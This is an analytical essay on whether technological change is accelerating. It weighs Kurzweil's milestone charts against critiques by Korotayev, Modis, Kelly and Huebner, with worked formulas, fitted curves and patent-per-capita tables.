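# Is innovation speeding up or slowing down? Modis, Huebner, Gordon and Bloom against the evidence for a singularity

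## Kurzweil's evidence that change is accelerating

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time in the future when technical progress becomes so fast that it permanently transforms human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he traces it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, to I. J. Good's 1965 paper on machines that design better machines, and to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote of a "technological singularity" in 1983. Kurzweil expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

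Kurzweil bases part of his case for a singularity on history. He argues that major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, have arrived ever faster, and he expects this to continue. Several critics doubt this argument. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, disputes whether the record of major events can support it. Jonathan Huebner, also a physicist, counts innovations per person and finds a decline. The economists Robert Gordon and Nicholas Bloom look at economic growth and at how much research produces for the effort put into it. If innovation is already slowing, the past gives much less reason to expect a singularity, though there may be other reasons to expect one.

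### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution speeds itself up because each stage builds the tools that make the next. DNA led to brains, brains led to technology, and technology now helps to design its own successors. He measures change in paradigm shifts, which are changes in the fundamental technical approach to something, and says their rate doubles about every decade. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he concluded from this that the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the twenty-first will amount to twenty thousand years' worth.

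If the rate of progress is 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade, and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The second contributes 10 × 4 = 40, the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, and all ten together 20,460. If the rate climbs smoothly within each decade, the total falls to about 14,800. By either method, the twenty-first century brings about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. That factor depends entirely on the doubling time, and would be 32 if the rate doubled every twenty years.

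Kurzweil separately claims that the power of information technology doubles about every year, and he can point to chips and prices as evidence. Paradigm shifts have no comparable measure, so someone has to draw up a list of them to show that they are speeding up.

### How the chart works

The best-known graph of such a list is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is an event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. On linear axes, nearly every event since the first stone tools would be crowded into one corner.

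The points fall close to a straight line, from two billion years between the origin of life and the first cells down to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. Kurzweil adds a version that combines fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, to show that the line does not depend on his choice of events. Another version uses "canonical milestones", clusters of related events that each count as one turning point, and its data come largely from Modis.

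Some entries from the canonical series, with dates as reproduced in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018), show how regular the series is.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
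| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, electricity, car | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The series reaches back ten billion years to the first stars and has 26 gaps between milestones. Each gap is between 34 and 90 per cent of the earlier milestone's age, with an average of 54 per cent. The straight line on the chart means only that each milestone is about twice as old as the next.

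### Three kinds of growth

Whether such a line points to a singularity depends on which curve produced it, and people who argue about the subject often confuse three different curves.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period. A quantity y with starting value y₀ and doubling time d follows the formula y = y₀ × 2^(t/d), where t is the time elapsed. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 1,024 after a century.

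In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The formula is y = C/(t\* − t), where t\* is a fixed date and C is a constant. If both are 100, the quantity is 1 in year 0, 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75 and 8 in year 87.5. The curve goes to infinity at year 100, where the formula divides by zero. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling M: y = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) plots a logistic with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at year 50 and a steepness of 0.1 next to the matching exponential. In year 30 the logistic is at 11.9 and the exponential at 13.5, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. By year 100 the logistic has reached 99.3 and the exponential 14,841.

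An exponential has no finite-time singularity because all its doublings take equally long. If each takes ten years, infinitely many take forever, so the value is finite at every date. The hyperbola's doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many fit into a hundred years. How much a curve has grown by a given date does not show whether it has a singularity. In year 99 the exponential example above stands at 955 and the hyperbola at only 100, yet the hyperbola overtakes it within the following year and has no value at year 100. Even the "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil claims for computing, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, remains finite at every date.

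Kurzweil accepts that growth rates will stay finite and writes that they will merely look vertical to people with unenhanced brains. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told a critic that by "singularity" he means something like the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outsiders can hardly see past, rather than a point of infinity.

### Korotayev's re-analysis

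Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, noticed that Kurzweil's data do not fit the name "exponential". An exponential makes a straight line when only the vertical scale is logarithmic, but Kurzweil's line is straight with both scales logarithmic, which makes it a power law and, in this case, a hyperbola. Korotayev points out that six pages after the first chart, Kurzweil prints the curve 1/x to illustrate a mathematical singularity but doesn't mention that it is the same curve.

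Korotayev turned each gap into a rate (a gap of 1,000 years becomes 0.001 shifts a year), measured time backwards from an unknown date t\*, and looked for the date that gave the smallest squared errors. For the canonical milestones he obtained

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

with an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation. With the constant rounded to 2, the formula gives 2/2,000 for the year 29, or one shift per millennium, and 2/200 for 1829, or one per century. Two billion years ago it gives about one per billion years.

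The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the rates span more than eight powers of ten, and over such a range errors by a factor of two barely lower R². The two quantities are also not independent, since the gap after an event cannot exceed the event's age when the next event is in the past too. The date of 2029 depends on a few recent points. Moving it a century later would lengthen the time from the wheel to the singularity by only 2 per cent, but would lengthen the time from the transistor from 79 years to 179.

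Taken literally, the formula also predicts about five new milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) adds only one for that period, the emergence of AI in 2023. Later historians may add others, but it would take about four more to match the formula.

Korotayev does not take the 2029 singularity literally, because of a precedent in population growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola of exactly this form, with its singularity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population left the curve in the early 1970s and began to move towards a logistic curve. For 2015 the formula gives 17.9 billion people, more than twice the true figure. The singularity therefore roughly marked the end of the trend the equation described. Korotayev reads 2029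 as a similar turning point, after which change is likely to slow down, and he thinks the slowing began some decades before that date, as it did with population.

Korotayev also proposes a mechanism: more people means more potential inventors, and better technology feeds more people, which together produce hyperbolic growth. He reports calculations by Alexey Fomin that fit this. In human history, population multiplied by about 2.8 from one milestone to the next, while the intervals between milestones shrank by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.8. If hyperbolic population growth drove the acceleration, that cause ended in the 1970s. Kurzweil would answer that machines will take over the inventing, and he says explicitly that the shift to nonbiological intelligence will let the trend continue. A list of past milestones can't show which of them is right, because people made all the inventions on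 it.

### The recency objection

A more basic doubt is whether the acceleration happened at all. Modis raised it about his own data in an "Afterthought" to his 2012 chapter. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook among his milestones because it was just as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that people are more aware of recent events than of remote ones, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

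The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made a related point in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. Kelly argued that a chart like Kurzweil's always puts the singularity at the date the chart is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same graph in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was due that year. Kelly mistakenly calls the straight line exponential, but he is right about the axis. A logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches zero, so the line can always continue downwards, from a hundred years to ten, to one, to a few days.

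The argument can be made exact. Let a be the age of an event, and suppose that remembered events fall evenly over logarithmic time, so that each is k times as old as the next. The next event then has the age a/k, and the gap between them is

gap = a − a/k = a × (1 − 1/k).

The gap is a fixed fraction of the age. Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(a) + log(1 − 1/k), a straight line with a slope of one. If k is 2, events that are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years old lie 400, 200 and 100 years apart. The corresponding rate is

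rate = 1/gap = C/(now − t), with C = k/(k − 1),

which is Korotayev's hyperbola, with its singularity in the year when somebody compiled the list. For k = 2 the constant C is also 2, within 3 per cent of the value he found. Nothing in the derivation requires history to speed up.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber lists the great developments of 40,000 years, which arrive at intervals that keep halving and converge on 2040. He tells the reader to take the list with a grain of salt, and suggests that people and their history books give a fixed amount of memory to each stretch of the past, with each stretch twice as long as the one after it. He then imagines a historian in 1525, looking back on Western printing around 1444, Columbus's arrival in America 48 years later, and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the intervals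 had kept halving, they would have added up to 96 years (48 + 24 + 12 and so on), and history would have converged in 1540.

Psychology lends the idea some support. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* (2017) describes a model of memory, backed by some neurological evidence, in which the brain compresses the past logarithmically and distinguishes older events less finely. But the model concerns individual brains over short spans, which is far from showing that an encyclopaedia compresses history in the same way. The historian Henry Adams provides better evidence, though it is ambiguous. Korotayev notes that in 1909 Adams calculated two dates for a singularity in human history. One was 1921, only twelve years ahead, as Kelly would expect, but the other was 2025, more than a century ahead.

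Kurzweil's reply to Kelly does not answer the recency objection. He calls it "utterly invalid" to extend a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale, and says that the charts show only that there has been acceleration. But the objection is to that very claim.

The better reply is that people working separately arrived at the same curve. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are one example, and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov's list is a stronger one. Around 2003, without knowing of Modis's work, Panov compiled twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. He used thirty references, most by Russian scientists, and shared none with Modis. When Korotayev fitted a curve to Panov's series, he got 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, again with an R² of 0.999. Korotayev says he had doubted such lists and began to take them seriously only when he saw this match.

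The match rules out the whims of a single compiler as the source of the curve, but all the compilers could still share a bias. Combining many lists reduces the errors that compilers make independently, but not the errors they have in common. Modis and Panov wrote within about a year of each other, so they looked back on history from the same point in time. Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about Kurzweil's historians, who are all contemporaries.

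The two lists also differ greatly in content. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between them "really weak". Modis and Panov chose different events and still got the same curve, so the curve does not depend on the particular events. The curves could match because change really was quickening and both lists reflect it, or equally because both authors divided the past into periods that get shorter towards the present.

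Fitted dates in the late 2020s are weak evidence that the acceleration is more than a trick of memory. A pure trick of memory should put the singularity around 2000, when the lists were compiled, and Panov's own method, applied to his own list, gave a date close to that, 2004. Compilers who hesitate over very recent events will also leave a long last gap, which pushes the fitted date later. Lists compiled in 1525 or 1800 would be a fairer test, if enough of them exist.

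Modis has since come to think that his data survive the objection. He argues that milestones of the very highest importance are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his results depend mostly on the six most recent ones, which date from the Renaissance onwards and are too recent to have been forgotten. This answers the worry about forgetting but does little to address the worry about Facebook, that people overrate what has just happened. That error would distort the results most in a period like this one, which covers only the last five or six centuries.

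Evidence that does not depend on a historian's judgement is worth more here. Kurzweil has some. As he says in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of the American population, while the Web took a few years. But somebody still has to choose which technologies to compare. Population figures are better, since they are estimates of a headcount and do not depend on anyone's sense of what was important. They followed a hyperbola for most of two thousand years, which is good evidence that at least one large part of human history really accelerated, but that acceleration stopped half a century ago.

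## Modis's objections to the milestone data and his S-curve alternative

Modis thought that Kurzweil had used the milestone data carelessly. In 2005 a forecasting journal asked Modis to review Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis (2006) admits in *The Singularity Myth* that he gave up around page 150. He had already found plenty to object to in the first chapter, whose graphs took all their data from two of his articles.

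Modis tried to collect independent lists of major events but, by his own account, did not succeed very well. The biochemist Paul Boyer sent him a list without dates, and Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both, and one of them was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Carl Sagan's list gave dates for the whole span from the big bang to modern times. Kurzweil then averaged thirteen of the lists, counted the average as a further list, and claimed fifteen independent sources. Modis later put the number of independent ones at twelve. These weaknesses also affect Modis's own forecasts, which he based on the same lists.

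He also objected to R², which Kurzweil prints on his graphs as a mark of quality. R² is a squared correlation, so it measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, even if they are far apart. If the data are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the curve gives 10, 20, 30 and 40, R² is exactly 1, although every value is wrong by a factor of ten. Modis prefers chi-square, which divides each point's distance from the curve by the point's uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up, so large misses always increase the total.

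### From dates to amounts of change

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change*, set out to measure how much change each milestone had brought. He put 302 events from thirteen lists into a histogram whose time buckets widen towards the past, and its clusters became his 28 canonical milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. He then defined

importance = change × time to the next milestone.

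He reasoned that an event matters more if it changes more, or if a longer time passes before something else changes the world again. Since all 28 milestones are of the highest rank, he assumed that they are equally important. Their importance is then a constant, 1 in his units, and the change each milestone brings is 1 divided by the number of years until the next one. Modern physics, around 1900, came fifty years before the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, so it scores 1/50, or 0.02.

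The calculation assumes that all milestones are equally important, which nobody has tested by measuring importance separately. Under that assumption, a milestone's score depends only on how soon the next one arrives. By this formula, the Internet brought roughly 70 million times as much change as the origin of life, because the next milestone came after 28 years rather than two billion. Modis also says that events sharing a date should pool their importance, which is hard to reconcile with giving the cluster around 1950 the same weight as any other milestone.

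Modis chose the widths of the buckets so that each would contain one cluster. If buckets widen by a steady factor and each yields one milestone, the milestones will be spaced fairly regularly on a logarithmic scale, so part of the pattern may come from the method.

### Two curves through the same points

Modis fitted two curves to these scores, with the number of the milestone, n, on the horizontal axis instead of the date. The exponential was

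change = e^(0.7554n − 23.749).

Each milestone on this curve brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is 0.47 times as long. The gaps after the Internet, milestone 28, are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on. This infinite series adds up to 13.4/(1 − 0.47), or about 25 years. So although the curve is exponential in the number of milestones, it has a finite-time singularity in calendar time, around 2020 if the Internet milestone is dated to 1995.

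The alternative was the rate of growth of a logistic curve, which has the shape of a bell:

change = Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(n − n₀))) × (1 + e^(a(n − n₀)))].

Here M is the total change that will ever accumulate, a is the steepness and n₀ is the midpoint. Modis obtained M = 0.1375, a = 0.7735 and n₀ = 27.89, which puts the peak around 1990. At the peak both brackets equal 2, so the change is Ma/4, or 0.0266, and the gap is 1/0.0266, or about 38 years. No gap on this curve can be shorter. The next milestone falls in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. (The 2002 article gives 2038 and 2083, because it counts from 2000.)

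Putting the milestone numbers into the two formulas shows where they part.

| Interval | Modis's dates | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern physics to DNA and transistor | 50 years | 61 years | 62 years |
| DNA and transistor to Internet | 45 years | 29 years | 42 years |
| Internet to next milestone | not known in 2002 | 13 years | 38 years |
| Next milestone to the one after | not known in 2002 | 6 years | 45 years |

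The exponential and logistic curves are almost the same before 1950, so the case for the logistic depended largely on one interval, the 45 years before the Internet. The dates for that interval came mainly from Modis's own list, because most of the other compilers had neglected the twentieth century. If the cluster around 1950 were 1.6 times as important as the average milestone, its score would fall on the exponential curve.

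Chi-square was 28.3 for the exponential and 20.2 for the logistic. For a correct curve, it should be close to the degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of fitted constants, which here is 25 for the exponential and 24 for the logistic. If each curve were true, chance would produce a fit at least this poor about 30 per cent of the time for the exponential and 70 per cent for the logistic, so the data exclude neither curve. A drop of 8.1 for one extra constant would normally be strong evidence for the logistic, but it depends on the error bars, and Modis arbitrarily assigned an average error for the last hundred years, where each cluster had only one entry. In 2006 he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

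Modis had also tried the method on thirteen evolutionary transitions from a book by Richard Coren, and got a peak around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though also fortuitous. An error of 130 years is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but very large for anyone who wants to know whether change is slowing down now. A peak in 1860 would put electricity, the car and the transistor on the downward slope.

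The downward slope comes from the choice of curve, not from the data. A logistic bell is symmetrical, so fitting one to the rising half automatically produces a falling half. Modis even uses this symmetry to conclude that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to go.

### Knees and ceilings

Modis's more general reason for preferring the logistic is that, in his view, nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field, so it follows an S-curve. On this view, every real-world exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and the main question is how far away the ceiling is.

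Kurzweil writes that technology is approaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth turns explosive. Modis replies that an exponential has no knee, because the point where it seems to shoot up depends on the scale of the graph. In his example, stretching the vertical axis moves the apparent knee from time 70 to time 7. He therefore redefines the knee as the moment when growth begins to have a serious impact on society, and asks how much of its ceiling growth has reached by then.

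Modis bases his upper limit on the point where an S-curve visibly departs from the exponential it first follows. If growth has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the difference is 0.13/0.87, or 15 per cent, which he thinks most people would notice. The ceiling is then 1/0.13, or between seven and eight times the present level. His lower limit, about 10 per cent, comes from an analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat until the seedlings reach a tenth of their full height. American oil production gave him a slightly lower figure, because it was at 7 per cent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses. It therefore had room to grow fourteenfold.

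A trend that still looks exponential could be at 12 per cent of its ceiling or at a billionth of it. Modis's own work on world population shows that the early part of a curve is a poor guide to its ceiling. He estimated a ceiling of 9 billion people when he fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century figures, but 1,750 billion, reached around the year 2700, when he used figures going back to the time of Christ. He gives the second estimate an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent, but even if it were reduced by that much, it would be almost fifty times the first.

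In 2012 Modis wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had at most three generations left, which meant less than eightfold further growth. He was discussing Intel's processors, but graphics chips allow a fair comparison over the same period. By Nvidia's figures, its largest had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 (the GK110) and 80 billion on a single piece of silicon in 2022 (the H100). That is elevenfold growth, so his limit was too low. He was right that growth would slow, however. The number doubled about every 2.9 years, and at the old pace of every two years it would have grown 32-fold.

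Kurzweil thinks transistor counts are the wrong measure. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, he says his own book also describes each technology as following an S-curve and leveling off. But a new technology then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits did from separate transistors. He argues that the number of calculations per second a dollar buys therefore keeps growing exponentially, and he thinks physics leaves room for it to grow by a further factor of trillions. He adds that software has improved too, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

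Modis answers that the series of S-curves saturates too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves together formed one large S-curve with a ceiling. He also offers a way to tell how close the ceiling is. The small curves last longest in the middle of the large one, and by the time they last only 30 per cent as long, the large one is 87 per cent complete. A worker who loads computers onto trucks and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is nearly exhausted. But the small curves are equally short when the large one is 13 per cent complete, so the worker would have to know that the longest one had already passed.

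Both men accept that there are ceilings but disagree about how high the ceiling for computing is, and two historical examples can't settle that. Vernor Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, asked how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence would require, and whether progress will get that far. If the ceiling lies above that level, an S-curve would not prevent a singularity in his sense.

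### The forecasts so far

The exponential fit has clearly failed. Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, noted that it predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. By the time Modis published *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), five were missing. Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone else might have included the smartphone. But one or two additions would not make the formula fit, because it predicts infinitely many milestones by about 2020. The failure is less of a problem for Kurzweil's forecast, which dates the Singularity to 2045 and never relied on this fit.

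The logistic did better, but it also missed. Modis now dates AI as a milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than he forecast and only 28 years after the Internet. The shortest gap on his 2002 curve, at its peak, was 38 years. His choice of milestone also fits a little awkwardly with his earlier statements. In 2022 he suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, along with a mission to Mars, might make up the milestone of 2033. His entry for 2023 reads "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", although in 2012 he doubted that Facebook belonged on the list.

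In 2025 Modis fitted the logistic again, to fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire. He drew them from 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. The new curve peaks between the Internet and AI, about a milestone later than the old one. Its peak is more than 40 per cent higher, which reduces the shortest possible gap between milestones to about 26 years. On this curve, the next milestone falls in 2050–2052. He judged the fit by R² and added two checks that would catch the kind of error he had found in Kurzweil's use of R². He did not fit an exponential for comparison.

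Modis has given different answers on whether AI will bring more change than the Internet. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023) he expected somewhat less, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he expects more. The difference is small. In the 2025 article, the Internet scores 1/28, or 0.0357, while AI scores 0.0350 if the fit uses all 128 events and 0.0363 if it uses only the 56 major ones. Under the equal-importance assumption, AI will count as having brought more change than the Internet if the next milestone comes before 2051, and less if it comes later, regardless of what AI does in the meantime.

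Modis's latest dates don't yet show a slowdown. From the Renaissance onwards, the gaps between his milestones are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Each gap is shorter than the one before, although they are shrinking less steeply than they were, which is why a logistic curve fits. The decline he forecasts would begin only with the milestone after AI.

He has two further reasons to expect it. One is an analogy with cream in coffee, which is easy to describe before anyone stirs it and once it is fully mixed, but complicated in between. Modis argues that complexity in general rises and then falls like this as disorder increases. But this holds for closed systems, and he acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is open. The analogy also doesn't explain why the peak should come now rather than in a million years.

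The other reason is population. By Modis's fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve peaks. He notes that a newborn needs about that long to start contributing, but he doesn't claim that this proves a connection. The connection would be weak anyway, because the world's population has kept rising since 1997, and with it the number of possible inventors.

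## Huebner's claim that innovation per person peaked in 1873

Modis treats population growth as a possible cause of change, whereas Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Navy's weapons centre in China Lake, California, included population in his measure of innovation. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he defined the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year divided by world population. He took this rate as a measure of how inventive the average person is, and concluded that it peaked in 1873.

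Huebner took his events from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. It lists 8,583 events, and he used the 7,198 that fall after the Dark Ages, starting in 1453. A few doubtful dates hardly matter among thousands of events, which is an advantage over Modis's 28 milestones. But the telephone counts the same as a small improvement to an existing device. Huebner accepts that the choice of events is subjective, but argues that the list is still useful if its compilers applied the same criteria to every period.

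### The bell curve

Huebner set out to test whether technology has an economic limit, which he expects people to reach before any physical one. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States, for example, but it would never pay for itself. If there is no limit, or only a very distant one, he expects the rate of innovation per person to grow exponentially, because each invention gives people more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should rise, peak when half of all feasible technology exists, and then fall towards zero, forming a bell curve.

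That holds for a constant population. Huebner assumed that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, and fitted this formula to the yearly data:

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × e^(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. With a constant population the curve would peak in 1832, but population growth moves the peak to 1873. By 2024 the rate falls below three, the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages. To find the level of technology, Huebner multiplied r by P and summed the results over time. He calculated that technology was at 85 per cent of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038.

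### Total innovation peaked a century later

Huebner grants that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. His formula shows how many more. In 1980 there were about 4.45 billion people, so the first part of the formula gives 15.11 × 4.45^0.3078, or 23.9. The exponential part reduces this to 39 per cent of that value, or 9.2 events a year per billion people. For 4.45 billion people, that is 41 events a year. U.S. Census Bureau figures for 1850 and 1900 imply a population of about 1.38 billion in 1873.

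| Year | World population (billions) | Events per billion people | Total events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.38 | 16.1 | 22 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 15.8 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.56 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

On Huebner's curve, total innovation therefore peaked around 1980, more than a century after innovation per person and close to the 1990 peak that Modis first found. The total matters more for how fast the world changes, because everyone can use the same invention, however large the population. The rate per person can indicate how hard it is to invent something new, but it is a good guide only if the number of people trying grows in proportion to the population.

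It also can't distinguish a world with a limit from a world without one, which is what Huebner used it for. He fitted an exponential to the level of technology up to 1873, and it grows by 0.7 per cent a year, doubling about once a century. On that curve, the number of new events per year would have doubled between 1900 and 2000, while world population rose 3.77-fold. The rate per person would therefore have fallen by 47 per cent even without a limit. The exponential had also barely separated from his bell-curve version by the time he wrote. In 2004 the exponential stands at 90 per cent of his supposed limit and the bell-curve version at 85 per cent.

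The rate can also fall without innovation nearing a limit, if the population grows mainly among people who produce few innovations. Suppose half a billion people make 20 innovations a year and another billion make none, a rate of 13.3 per billion. If the second group grows to 3.5 billion, the rate drops to 5, although nobody has become less inventive. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, interpreted the decline roughly this way, as a fall in the percentage of the world's people who produce innovations. The economists Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, found that innovation is concentrated enough for this to matter. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people produced half of its innovations.

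Huebner considered other denominators and thought population was the cautious choice. World output per head rose 9.62-fold over the twentieth century, and spending on education probably kept pace with it, so dividing by either would make the decline about 2.55 times as steep. This is a fair point if the denominator is meant to measure effort. But output per head is also one of the main things that technology improves, and a nearly tenfold rise is hard to reconcile with a century of declining innovation.

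### Where the limit comes from

The area under a bell curve is finite, so choosing one guarantees a limit whatever the data. Adding up Huebner's curve gives a total of about 8,600 events from the end of the Dark Ages onward, of which about 7,300 had happened by 2004, leaving about 1,300 for the entire future. A falling rate per person doesn't imply such a limit. If the world produced 40 such events a year forever while its population kept growing, the rate per person would keep falling, but the total would grow without limit.

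*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), in *New Scientist*, reported Huebner's picture of technology as a tree, in which inventors have found the trunk and most of the main branches, such as transport and energy, and are now filling in twigs and leaves. Modis told Adler that he too expected a decline, but a long, slow one, with as much change ahead as behind. Both men fitted bell-shaped curves to lists of events, but Huebner concluded that 15 per cent of the total remained and Modis concluded that half did. Their estimates depend heavily on the details of the curve and the list.

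Huebner's percentages are hard to check even though 2018 has passed, because the limit they are measured against comes from the same fitted curve. The yearly totals would be easier to check. The curve predicts about 29 events in 2014 and 23 in 2024, and a new edition of the chronology, compiled by the same standards, could test those figures.

### Whether the list treats all periods alike

If compilers favour recent events, as the critics of Kurzweil's chart suspect, the true decline is steeper than the one Huebner found. Huebner calls his estimate conservative for a similar reason. The chronology has 37 entries about space shuttle flights from 1981 to 2003. The first flight tested new technology, but the later ones arguably did not, and without such entries the recent rate would be even lower.

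But the shuttle flights make up only about 4 per cent of the events on his curve for those years, and he doesn't say how many nineteenth-century entries were also minor improvements. The flights also count against his main assumption, because compilers who include the thirtieth flight of a spacecraft may not be applying the standard they applied to the steam engine.

A bias in the other direction seems at least as likely. A book has to stay a reasonable length, so its compilers must be more selective as events become more frequent. To match the rate per person of 1873, Bunch and Hellemans would have needed about 98 entries for the year 2000, compared with 36 on the fitted curve. A chronology that gave each decade a similar number of pages would show a falling rate per person whenever population grew.

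Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". This objection is strange, because his own chart rests on fifteen lists of the same kind. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, more usefully suggested tracking capabilities such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said that some of these have grown exponentially and others have not.

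The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 comparison by Woodley, who found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, so Huebner's figures don't just reflect the choices of two compilers. But Murray's inventory ends in 1950, so it can't confirm the steepest part of the decline.

Buera and colleagues built a larger and newer collection, using language models to identify 54,079 innovations, up to 1999, from English Wikipedia. Innovations per person rose steadily in the United States for two centuries. In Britain they have stagnated since the height of the Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France they fell after the Second World War. Huebner's decline therefore appears in parts of Europe but not in the United States, which has led the world in innovation for about a century.

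Wikipedia has no page limit, so it avoids one of the problems with a printed chronology, but it may well make recency bias worse, since almost any product of the late twentieth century can have an article. Buera and colleagues checked their data against patents, but they compared countries between 1970 and 1999, which can't show whether Wikipedia's editors apply the same standards to inventions from 1880 and 1980.

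### Patents per head

Huebner's second series avoids judgements of importance and the problem of fast-growing poor countries. He divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population, and found that the rate peaked in 1916 and then declined overall, with an upturn in the 1990s. He thought this looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

The upturn continued. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) lists 45,651 patents for inventions and designs in 1916, of which 3,767 went to foreign residents. The remaining 41,884 come to 411 per million Americans. The table below continues the series with the same office's figures, as reproduced in the University of Kansas' *Patents Issued and Trademarks Registered to U.S. Residents by State* for 2020 and the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *National Comparative Data* for 2025. The 2020 and 2025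 figures are for fiscal years, which end in September.

| Year | Patents to US residents | US population (millions) | Patents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 41,884 | 102 | 411 |
| 1985 | 43,174 | 238 | 181 |
| 2001 | 98,317 | 285 | 345 |
| 2020 | 188,344 | 331.5 | 568 |
| 2025 | 161,616 | 342 | 473 |

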